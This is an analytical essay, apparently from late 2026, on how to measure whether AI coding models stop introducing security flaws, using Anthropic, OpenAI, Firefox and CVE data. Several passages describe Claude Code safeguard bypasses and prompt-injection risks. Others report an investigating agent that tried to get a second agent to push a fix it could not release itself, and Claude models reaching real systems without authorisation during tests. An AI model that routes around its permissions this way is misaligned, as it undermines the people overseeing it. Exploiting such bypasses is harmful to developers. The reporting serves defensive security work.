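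Progress could be much faster than these trends suggest, because training for security can raise the scores. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes a training method that teaches an agent to plan for security and test for it. On four benchmarks, the method increased the share of answers that both worked and were secure, including for types of flaw that the training had not covered. It did not make the agent worse at ordinary programming. If the leading labs did the same on a large scale, the best model's score could rise sharply within a single release.

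Passing all 80 of Veracode's tasks would not prove that a model writes no security flaws. By the 3/n rule, the model could still fail almost 4% of similar tasks.

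## The target for one lab's own products

A lab could learn from its own software how often its model introduces flaws in everyday work, which public tests can't show. Unlike the Linux kernel's maintainers, it has logs of which model wrote each change. It also controls review and release, and can trace a repair back to the change that introduced the flaw.

Anthropic also has many code changes to count. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its main codebase. On average, each engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025.

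### From plan to release at Anthropic

Suppose an Anthropic engineer wanted to add the invoice page from the earlier example. In the first security check, before any code exists, Claude reads the project's design document, compares it with MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' techniques) and suggests precautions. It can also search an internal index of policies, past decisions and related systems, where it might find that accounting staff need to open every invoice. If Claude rates the risk low enough, the team can approve its own project. Clinton considers this check less important than it used to be. Engineers can now build several prototypes in hours, so catching a bad design early no longer saves months of work.

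Claude is given written security rules when it writes code. The rules are in files named CLAUDE.md, which the coding agent Claude Code reads as instructions. When an agent discovers a new type of bug, a rule against it is added to the relevant file. For example, after one missing ownership check, the file might require every page with customer data to check that the visitor owns the data. These rules are useful because models almost never guess such policies in tests, but they only help after somebody has found or foreseen the mistake.

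A plugin also has Claude look for common vulnerabilities as it writes code. Claude does this work on remote machines that can contact only approved addresses, so if it follows a malicious instruction hidden in a file, it has few places to send stolen data.

Once the engineer submits the page, several review agents examine it, each with a narrow task, as do static analysis tools. Further tests check rules such as "user A can never read user B's data", which the invoice page broke. Clinton argues that separate agents "do not share biases and blindspots". That claim is too strong if they all run on Claude, and Clinton doesn't mention using another company's model. In Song's experiment, two Claude sessions shared about half of their findings, although giving each agent a different task should reduce the overlap.

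Whether a person must then approve the page depends on the code it belongs to. Anthropic sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere, Claude can approve a change, and people later check a sample of those approvals, weighted towards risky ones. A new AI reviewer starts on probation, with a person approving its comments, while the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Clinton doesn't give the share of these planted changes that the reviewers catch. That share would be a direct estimate of the catch rate, though a high one, because the team can plant only flaws it has thought of.

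Clinton does give two other results. The share of changes that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic required the agents to prove their findings. This could mean that the reviewers catch more problems, that more changes have problems, or both. Anthropic also worked out that its present checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Those bugs had all escaped earlier checks, so they were probably harder to catch than most.

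A gain of this size might not offset the growth in code. Suppose the new checks stopped a third of the flaws that used to escape. With eight times as much code and flaws introduced at the same rate, more than five times as many would still get through. To keep that number from rising, Claude would have to introduce flaws about 81% less often than whoever wrote the code before. Clinton doesn't publish the rate at which flaws are introduced, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it has fallen that far.

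Before release, the page would go to staging, where Anthropic periodically scans the running system by attacking it and hires outside testers for major launches. It is now introducing continuous AI-run attacks there. After release, it relies on simulated break-ins, regular scans and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

Claude also investigates alerts in the live system, where it can write a fix but not release it. After a model upgrade, the investigating agent asked another Claude agent, which had permission to write code, to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. Clinton concluded that security teams should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on its instructions. Human reviewers also make mistakes. In a separate system that screens Anthropic's training tasks, they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms,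 according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### OpenAI's scanner on OpenAI's code

OpenAI used Codex Security, then called Aardvark, on its own code before selling the tool. The scanner first reads a codebase and writes a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. People can correct this document. The scanner then searches for vulnerabilities, tries to confirm them in an isolated copy of the system, and proposes fixes.

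In the post introducing the product, OpenAI reported that early internal use had exposed "many" real issues, and named two. One was a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a company's server send requests. The other was a critical authentication flaw that crossed the boundary between customers. OpenAI's security team patched the issues within hours.

This is good evidence that the scanner finds serious flaws and that OpenAI acts on them quickly, and it is also evidence that earlier checks missed them. OpenAI didn't say how old the flaws were, whether a model had written them, or how much code the scanner had searched. It gave more detail about its testers' code, where the scanner found 11,353 flaws of high or critical severity in 1.2 million changes, or about one per 106. Readers could judge OpenAI's models far better if it published the same figure for its own code every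 quarter, split by author.

### More than thirty fixes in Claude Code

The best public record for a single product is for Claude Code. Pik (2026), in *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, reviewed Anthropic's notes on every release from April to early June 2026 and found more than thirty security fixes. Pik's company, Backslash Security, sells tools for managing AI coding agents, but it reproduced some of the flaws on old versions.

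One of them involved `find`, a standard command for locating files:

```
find . -name "*.log"
find . -name "*.log" -delete
```

The first line lists log files and the second deletes them. Claude Code treated `find` as a read-only command. A developer who let Claude run any `find` command without asking therefore also let it delete files and, through another option, run any program. An attacker could exploit this by hiding an instruction in a file that Claude would read.

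Most of the flaws that Pik described in detail were failures of a protection that the user believed was working.

| Fixed in 2026 | Protection | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Permission only to search for files | Claude could also delete files or run programs |
| 28 May | A block on deleting the user's home folder | Adding a slash to the folder's name got around it |
| 28 May | A company's list of forbidden outside tools | One malformed entry switched off the whole list |
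| 28 May | A company gateway that monitors Claude Code | The gateway could receive a user's personal login token |
| 2 June | A prompt before risky actions | Claude could change files that run when a terminal opens, without asking |
| 3 June | A ban on reading secret files | Claude's search tools still showed their contents |

All of these were escaped flaws. Claude Code first came out in February 2025, so even the oldest had probably existed for less than two years, compared with 27 years for the mistake in OpenBSD. But the release notes give only the date of each fix, not when the flaw entered the code or who wrote it. The flaws therefore show that Anthropic's process let new vulnerabilities reach users while Claude was writing much of the company's code, but not that Claude wrote the faulty code.

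Pik attributes the flaws to how coding agents work, not to carelessness. A coding agent reads text from strangers and can run commands on the developer's computer, so it needs a layer of checks to predict what each command will do. Those predictions can go wrong in many ways. One check examined only the first 50 parts of a compound command, so an attacker could put the harmful part in position 51. Each release also adds features that the checks have to cover. The number of flaws could therefore stay constant even if Claude's code were becoming safer per line.

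The count of thirty is probably incomplete, since a count based on release notes would miss any fix the notes left out. Pik wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed every issue in the analysis, but on 20 May SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had silently patched a flaw discovered by an outside researcher, who said an attacker could have used it to steal data. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) explains that the flaw affected the part of Claude Code that restricts outgoing connections to approved addresses.

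More flaws became public after Pik's count ended. On 25 June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) described how Claude Code's `/copy` command saved responses to a fixed-name file that any other user of the same computer could read. Four days later, SecurityWeek covered a demonstration in which a harmless-looking project made Claude Code give an attacker control of the developer's machine.

CyberScoop's *AI's constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* reports that Claude Code had 16 new versions in the first half of June and OpenAI's Codex had 6. These figures count releases rather than security fixes, so they can't be used to compare the two products' security. Even a count of fixes could mislead, because a company can report fewer by searching less or disclosing less. Pik considers Anthropic's notes the most detailed of any coding agent's, and points out that the rival agents Cursor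 and GitHub Copilot have had serious flaws of the same kinds.

A fix also doesn't protect everyone immediately. Claude Code updates itself by default, but some companies delay new versions to test them, and a session that is already open keeps running the old version. Meanwhile, attackers can read in Anthropic's notes what was wrong with that version. Pik found no public evidence that anyone had exploited these flaws.

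### A leak, three flaws and a poisoned package

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code users receive to the readable code programmers write. The Hacker News (2026) reported that anyone could use it to recover nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Leak Did Not Expose Customer Data* reported that by the next morning, Anthropic had used a copyright request to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations.

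If Anthropic's account of the cause is right, a simple automatic check that rejected any release with a source map would have prevented the leak, but a model that wrote perfect code would not have. Anyone judging the lab's promise has to decide in advance whether release settings count as code. There is a good case that they should, since a mistake in them let strangers read what the owner meant to keep private, and models increasingly write these settings.

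The leak also let outsiders search the code for vulnerabilities. Phoenix Security began within hours and narrowed 100 suspected flaws to three confirmed ones. Its report, *Claude Code Critical vulnerability*, traces all three to Claude Code pasting unchecked text into commands before running them. This is the same mistake as in the first invoice example, with the operating system in place of the database. This type of flaw is among the oldest and best documented, and it was in a leading AI lab's own security-sensitive product. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022*, a public database entry for one of the three, lists the security firm VulnCheck as the assigner of the CVE number. A count limited to flaws the lab catalogued itself could miss such cases.

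A third problem that day came from outside Anthropic. Attackers had put a malicious version of axios on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages. Many programs use axios to send web requests. VentureBeat warned that people who installed or updated Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC may have received the malicious version. No review of Anthropic's own code would have found it.

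The fairest way to judge such components is by what was publicly known at the time, as with new attacks on encryption. A model that adds a package version with a published vulnerability has introduced a flaw. Cases where attackers tampered with a package that everyone had reason to trust should be counted separately. Such cases still matter to customers, and the lab can reduce them, for example by waiting a few days before accepting new versions.

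### Breaches that flawless code would not prevent

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. They got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT, not through Claude. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) treated the episode as a sign of wider weaknesses in corporate security.

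According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The test took place under a programme that allows outsiders to look for vulnerabilities at Anthropic, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered "a limited set" of systems, but said they never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the consequences for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied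 that it had minimized its access to data, in line with good research practice. Neither side named the vendors or the flaws, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its vendors' software. If so, Anthropic's code withstood one capable attacker for a few days. This is somewhat encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the code has no flaws, and the claim comes from the company under attack. The account also shows why fully meeting the target would not have kept the salary data private, since Cathedral could attack the vendors' software instead.

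People can breach a system without exploiting a flaw in its code, for example by misusing a valid login. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. The group reportedly used the login details of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and located the model with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

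### Security work for 150 engineers

In April 2026, Anthropic had one of the best flaw-finding models in the world but still decided it needed many more people working on security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers stayed for three months on average, the effort took about 37 person-years, not counting the researchers' time or the delayed features.

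Anthropic doesn't say how much of this time went to security alone, or how many flaws the engineers fixed. Most of the results it lists are ways to limit damage. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and required internal services to prove their identity to one another. These measures would be useful even if Claude never introduced another flaw, since they also hinder an intruder who gets in through a vendor or with a stolen password.

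In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Someone had left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic admitted that its spring work had missed such tests, and that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

### What a lab could publish

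A lab that wanted outsiders to believe its promise could start by publishing how many changes were written by a model alone, by a person alone, and by both together. With the thirty or so fixes in Claude Code, for example, if Claude had written 80% of comparable changes and 24 of 30 flaws, its rate of flaws per change would be the same as people's. If it had written only 15 of the flaws, its rate would be a quarter of theirs. The lab would have to compare changes of similar size and risk, because people may keep the most delicate work for themselves.

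For each escaped flaw, the lab could publish the severity, the author type and the date when the flaw entered the code. Version-control software records which change last touched each line, so investigators can often work out the date, although later edits sometimes obscure it. Grouping flaws by that date would show whether code from a 2027 model was better than code from a 2026 model had been at the same age. The lab would need to keep updating each group for several years. It could delay publishing the technical details until customers had installed the repairs.

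An outside audit would test whether the lab's own searches were missing many flaws. The auditors should choose changes at random, with the authors' identities hidden. Anthropic's internal sample, which favours risky changes, is better for catching flaws but can't directly show how common they are. Suppose a tenth of changes are risky and 2% of those have a flaw, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.38%, but the rate in a sample where half the changes are risky would be 1.1%. Auditors who knew how heavily the sample favoured risky changes could correct for this.

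Auditing 3,000 random changes at an hour each would take one person about a year and a half, much less work than the April effort. If a thorough audit found nothing, the 3/n rule would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the introduction rate. Anthropic accepts outside scrutiny in some cases, since it already planned to work with METR, an independent AI evaluator, on a review of its July incidents. That weakens the objection a lab might raise that outsiders would see its secrets.

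Finally, the lab could publish the results of its bug bounty and outside attack tests. Clinton mentions both but gives no results. A low number of valid reports may only mean that few people looked, so the lab should also say how many researchers took part, what it paid, and which products and types of flaw it excluded. If it doubled its rewards, kept at least as many researchers searching, and still received fewer valid reports of serious flaws in new code, that would be good evidence that such flaws were becoming rarer.

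## The target for the whole internet

For most people, flaws in Claude Code matter less than flaws in their browser, their bank's website or their home security camera. Read most broadly, the labs' promise is that AI models will stop adding new vulnerabilities to any software people use. No lab controls enough of the world's code to keep that promise alone. It would also be hard to confirm that the labs had kept it together, because there is no common record of who or what wrote each change.

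### What a lab does not control

Much of the software people rely on is older than any AI model that can program. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's models found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Even if a model never introduced a security bug, that alone would not remove older flaws like this one.

People will also keep writing code, and so will weaker models, some of which can't be withdrawn because people have already downloaded their weights. If Anthropic's next model wrote flawless programs, a developer who used a rival's model, or last year's because it was cheaper, would still introduce flaws at the old rate.

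Repairs are harder too. A lab has a paid security team that can patch its own product within hours, but volunteers maintain many of the open-source projects the internet depends on. Even when they write a fix, it still has to reach the devices that need it. Schneier (2026), a cryptographer and security writer, gives the example of ballot scanners used in 21 American states. Researchers disclosed a flaw in the scanners that reveals the order in which people voted. Nearly four years later, somebody used the flaw to analyse Georgia's May 2026 primary, with a coding agent and publicly available records.

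Sometimes the owner knows about a flaw and doesn't remove it. Secure Boot is meant to stop attackers from tampering with a computer before its operating system starts. According to a report that Schneier quotes, it was trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years because Microsoft had never revoked its approval of 11 pieces of start-up software known to be defective.

### The balance of latent flaws

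A simple sum shows how old flaws, new flaws and repairs fit together:

latent flaws next year = latent flaws this year + flaws introduced − flaws removed

Here, the flaws introduced are only the escaped ones. Take some invented figures. The world's software has 100,000 latent flaws. Over a year, people introduce 10,000 more and AI models introduce 5,000, while developers find and fix 30,000:

100,000 + 10,000 + 5,000 − 30,000 = 85,000

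If every lab had succeeded completely and AI models had introduced no flaws, there would be 80,000 latent flaws after a year, about 6% fewer. If only one lab had succeeded, and its models would otherwise have introduced 2,000 of the 5,000 flaws from AI models, the total would be 83,000.

The public could not observe any of these results, because latent flaws are unreported. Neither the 85,000 nor the 80,000 would appear in a catalogue, and the catalogues would list about 30,000 flaws in each case.

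In practice, cleaner new code would leave slightly less to find. Developers in the example remove 30,000 of 115,000 flaws, or 26%. Suppose they remove the same share every year, and that new flaws are as easy to find as old ones. They would then remove these numbers:

| Year | AI introduces 5,000 flaws a year | AI introduces none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 28,700 | 4% |
| 5 | 19,500 | 15,600 | 20% |
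| 10 | 16,000 | 11,200 | 30% |

Changes in how hard people search would hide a 4% drop in the first year. The gap widens later because developers gradually run out of old flaws to find. After that, they can find only about as many flaws each year as programmers introduce, which is 15,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Public totals could become a fair test of the labs' promise, but in this example that would take years, and the amount of searching would have to stay the same.

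### What the 2026 totals measure

The amount of searching has grown. On 18 November, Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that the year's CVE entries had reached 100,000. Cisco Talos, a security research group, counted 48,196 for all of 2025. Most of the increase came as the year went on. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

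Microsoft's figures rose even faster. In *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, Krebs (2026) reports 1,093 fixes in the company's November release and more than 1,400 in October's, up from about 100 a month a year earlier. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted every flaw Microsoft published in its own products and found 97 for March and 1,475 for October.

Microsoft credits AI with helping to find the flaws, and its programmers can't have become 15 times more careless in seven months. The list of affected products also suggests that the search for flaws changed. Excel had the most flaws of any component in 2026, with 259. In the same months of 2025, a Windows networking service had the most, with 65. Excel is decades old, so it's much more likely that people searched it harder than that its code suddenly got worse.

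Other companies noticed the same surge in the spring. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, had more than five times as many patches as usual. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes only 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. But that count leaves out much of what Anthropic's partners found. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that flaws which companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch don't appear in Anthropic's public records.

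The totals do give a rough idea of what better models could prevent. About 10,000 of the entries for 2025, or a fifth, were for cross-site scripting, SQL injection or unsafe deserialization, which is the type of mistake Kimi K3 made with an uploaded settings file. Programmers have known for years how to avoid all three. A model that reliably avoided them could write much safer code, although the mistakes in old code would remain.

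The number of exploited flaws has not grown as fast as the number found. KBY Technologies found that Microsoft had marked 21 of its flaws from the first eleven months of 2026 as exploited, compared with 23 in the same months of 2025, even though its total number of flaws was 4.7 times as high. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities across all vendors by the end of August, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds.

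VulnCheck's figures are less reassuring. In November the French news site Clubic reported that VulnCheck put the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much as before. If that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, to about 1,400. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a similar share for flaws that AI helped to find, of which attackers had exploited 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%. The American cybersecurity agency CISA is much stricter about what it lists in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. By 10 November it had added only 217 flaws in 2026, some of which dated from earlier years.

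These counts are useful for deciding what to patch first, but none of them separates flaws that programmers introduced this year from older flaws that had gone unnoticed.

### Why fixes lag behind

The removed part of the balance depends on repairs, and by one count these have been very slow. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's review of the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks the flaws it finds in open-source software. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. (That CISA's total is also 217 is a coincidence.)

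Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on the dashboard that accompanies the ledger. As of 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 629. In September, VulnCheck could not reconcile the ledger with the 421 fixes that Anthropic then claimed, and suspected that nobody had checked the ledger properly. Since then, the count of fixes has risen by 15 in the ledger and by 208 on the dashboard.

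Even the higher figure is only 12% of the reported flaws. VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with 37,966 "reported findings", which gives a rate below 1%, but that comparison is unfair. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines those 37,966 as every crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked them, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's figures and found some of the criticism justified and some based on a misreading.

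On 22 May, the dashboard showed that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to a post hosted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. The patched share has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Checking is also a bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Claude's findings, but only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers after this check. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest. It sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without an independent check, which is faster but leaves the checking to them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities.

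OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 to reduce this burden. Engineers from Trail of Bits work full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects, including curl, Python and the Go language. They agree with each project's maintainers on what help it needs, reproduce every suspected flaw, remove duplicates, correct severity ratings and often write the patch. By the launch, they had identified hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches.

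The models saved the engineers a lot of time. One set of runs built a fuzzing system in less than a day, a job that Trail of Bits estimated would normally take at least several weeks. Another system worked out the pattern behind each mistake in old CVE entries and searched for the same pattern elsewhere. But OpenAI wrote that its models still produce many false positives, so an engineer reviewed every issue before a maintainer saw it. This review limits how many projects the programme can help. It started with 19, while Anthropic has already reported flaws in 680.

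Letting models write and apply patches alone would be faster. But *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 1Password study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, concluded that this currently seems more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix the flaw, at least for complex flaws. A patch that closes one flaw and opens another shouldn't count as a removal.

### Firefox and the argument that flaws are finite

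Mozilla has gone further than most in trying to eliminate the existing flaws in its software. In 2025, it fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in Firefox each month, according to a chart that Willison reproduced. In February 2026, it began searching Firefox's code with the newest AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Across all releases and sources of reports, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, three more than in the previous 15 months combined.

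Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. One flaw that Mozilla described was a 20-year-old bug in the code for XSLT, a language for converting documents from one format to another. The code saved the memory address of a table entry, then ran a step that could make Firefox rebuild the table elsewhere and release the old memory. The code then kept using the old address. Each step looks reasonable by itself, which may be why testers and reviewers missed the combination for so long.

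Any one of the 180 flaws would usually not be enough to take over a computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla treats bugs with certain dangerous symptoms as serious and fixes the cause, generally without testing whether an attacker could use them. Although the flaws were easy to find, the effort still took a lot of human work, with more than 100 people contributing code.

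*The zero-days are numbered*, by Mozilla's Firefox team, argued that defenders could now win decisively. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the developers know about it.) Until recently, an attacker could spend months of expert work looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to find all of them. If a model can find flaws cheaply, defenders can afford to search all their code. Mozilla had found no type of flaw that people could discover but Mythos Preview could not. It also hadn't seen the model find any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doubted that future models would uncover strange new kinds. "The defects are finite", it wrote, and it expected developers to be able to find them all.

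Any program has a finite number of flaws at a given moment, but developers run out only if they remove flaws faster than they introduce them. Later Firefox releases suggest that Mozilla had not run out by November. Krebs reported that Firefox 160, released on 10 November, fixed almost 100 CVEs, about half of them high severity. That is far fewer than in April but still several times the monthly number in 2025, though the comparison is rough because one CVE entry can cover several bugs. The flaws may include both old ones that Mythos Preview missed and new ones introduced since April. If most were old, Mozilla's optimism may only have been premature, but if most were new, better searching alone will never eliminate Firefox's flaws.

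The claim about strange new bugs is also weaker than it sounds, because Mozilla could judge only the bugs Mythos Preview found. A stronger model might find flaws that neither Mythos Preview nor an expert would notice.

Mozilla's argument relies on Firefox being built from parts that people can understand separately. In a footnote, Mozilla warned that if AI does more of the development, programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. The defects would still be finite, but developers might not be able to find them all. Mozilla therefore called human-comprehensibility essential, especially for browsers and operating systems.

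Mozilla plans to scan each change as it enters the code to catch new flaws. Chrome provides some early evidence that quick scanning can work. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Chrome's developers fixed three within days of their introduction. OpenAI doesn't say whether those three reached any users first. But a public total that counts a 20-year-old flaw and a three-day-old flaw as one removal each would hide how old the flaws were, which is the difference that matters most for the labs' promise.

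### Has the number of discoveries peaked?

On 14 September 2026, Schneier predicted that the number of vulnerabilities would keep increasing as AI got better at finding them, then decrease as the models ran out of flaws to find. He left open how high the number would go and how soon it would start to fall.

The first half of the prediction came true within a month. By KBY Technologies' count, Microsoft published 998 flaws in September and 1,475 in October. The total then fell to 1,115 in November, which could be the start of the predicted decline or a quieter month. The total had also fallen in August, from 662 to 457, before more than doubling in September. Microsoft's next monthly release is due on 8 December.

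Sources disagree even on whether Microsoft's monthly flaw count rose or fell in November. Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, called that month's release the largest yet, but KBY Technologies counted 1,093 flaws in it, down from 1,408 in October. The counts may differ because Microsoft also lists flaws in other companies' software, which KBY Technologies leaves out. Chrome's figures don't show a clear trend either, since Google fixed 213 flaws in it on 3 November and nine the following week.

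There is no clear sign of a peak for software as a whole. Krebs quotes an estimate of 95,000 CVE entries on 10 November, and the total had passed 100,000 eight days later. The figures are rounded and come from different people, so they can't give a reliable daily rate, but they don't suggest a decline.

A fall could also happen without flaws running out. Companies might spend less on searching, or maintainers might get so far behind that new reports wait longer for a CVE number. A better model could then start another rise, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox a few months after Opus 4.6. The best evidence for Schneier's decline would be a stronger model finding very little in code that earlier models had already searched.

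### More code

The number of flaws introduced each year also depends on how much code people and models write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. Code changes submitted per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

That is encouraging for ordinary quality, but it is little evidence of security. A firm reverses a change when somebody notices a problem, and the invoice page could show customers each other's bills for years without anyone noticing.

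Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. If flaws grow with coding activity, models and checks would together have to cut escaped flaws per change by 64% to keep the yearly total from rising. If flaws grow only with releases, a 23% cut would be enough.

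The truth is probably in between, because some of the extra code never reaches users, but a single release can contain far more changes than before. The downloads matter too, because a flaw in a program that nobody installs adds to the world's total but does little harm. A fair count would give more weight to a flaw in a browser than to one in an abandoned hobby project.

### Tracing a flaw to the change that introduced it

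The most direct test of the labs' promise would be to take each new CVE entry and find out who or what introduced the flaw. For the invoice page, an investigator would start with the repair:

```diff
- "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?"
+ "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND customer_id = ?"
```

The minus sign marks the line that the repair removed. Most projects use the version-control software Git, whose `blame` command shows which commit, or recorded change, last modified that line. Here it was the commit that created the page. If the description of that commit names Claude Code as a co-author, the investigator can link the flaw to AI.

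This can go wrong in several ways. If somebody has re-indented the file since, `blame` may point to that person. If the repair had put the ownership check on a new line, there would be no removed line to trace. Or the page may have been safe while only accounting staff could open it, and the flaw came from a later change that opened it to customers, even though the line with the missing check is older.

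Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026) applies this method to public security notices. It finds the repair, traces the affected lines and looks for signs of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then reads the repair to identify the flaw and judges whether the suspected change caused it. This last step removes cases where an AI tool only edited the same file.

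Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them of high or critical severity. One was in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can control through chat apps. OpenClaw checked each sender's display name, as well as their permanent ID, against a list of approved users, so an attacker could get in by changing their display name to an approved ID.

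Of the 46,831 notices the tracker had examined, only 24% had a repair it could use. The 78 are therefore about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 flaws it could have traced. That is probably far below AI's real share, because the tracker misses any AI-written change without a label and can't examine private code. Flaws also take months or years to come to light, so many of those fixed by March 2026 must have entered the code before AI agents were writing much of it. The tracker can also overcount. Vibe Security Radar (2026) acknowledges that `blame` can pick the wrong change and that the Google model can misjudge borderline cases, but gives no error rate.

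Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that AI-linked CVE entries rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. AI-written code may have been getting worse, but the count would also rise if developers used AI more, labelled it more often or searched AI-written projects harder for vulnerabilities. A few projects can also dominate such small numbers. Of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on the tracker's front page, five were in OpenClaw. Eight involved Claude Code, perhaps because many people use it and leave its label in place.

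To turn these counts into a rate, researchers would need to know how much code AI wrote in the same projects. They could then compare AI's share of the flaws with its share of the changes, as a lab could for Claude Code, and wouldn't need the public CVE total.

A few dozen large open-source projects would be enough to start with, if they knew which changes AI had written. The Linux kernel's failed attempt suggests that asking contributors to label these changes isn't reliable. Coding tools could add a label to every change automatically, and projects could forbid anyone to remove it, but code that a developer copied from a chat window would still be unlabeled.

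## How earlier promises to eliminate vulnerabilities turned out

It could take years to trace enough new flaws to judge the AI labs' promises, but software makers have promised to end vulnerabilities since the 1990s, and most of those promises have had time to succeed or fail. The boldest promises, to eliminate every flaw in a product, failed quickly or survived only because the maker defined "flaw" narrowly. The makers who did best used a tool that rejects flawed code, and they usually promised less.

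### Oracle's "Unbreakable" database

In November 2001 Larry Ellison, the chief executive of the database company Oracle, launched an advertising campaign with the slogan "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." A month later David Litchfield, a British security researcher, revealed a buffer overflow in Oracle's application server that could let an attacker break in over the internet. According to The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002), Litchfield had also found at least seven flaws that Oracle was still fixing, including a serious one that had been in every version of the database since at least 1999.

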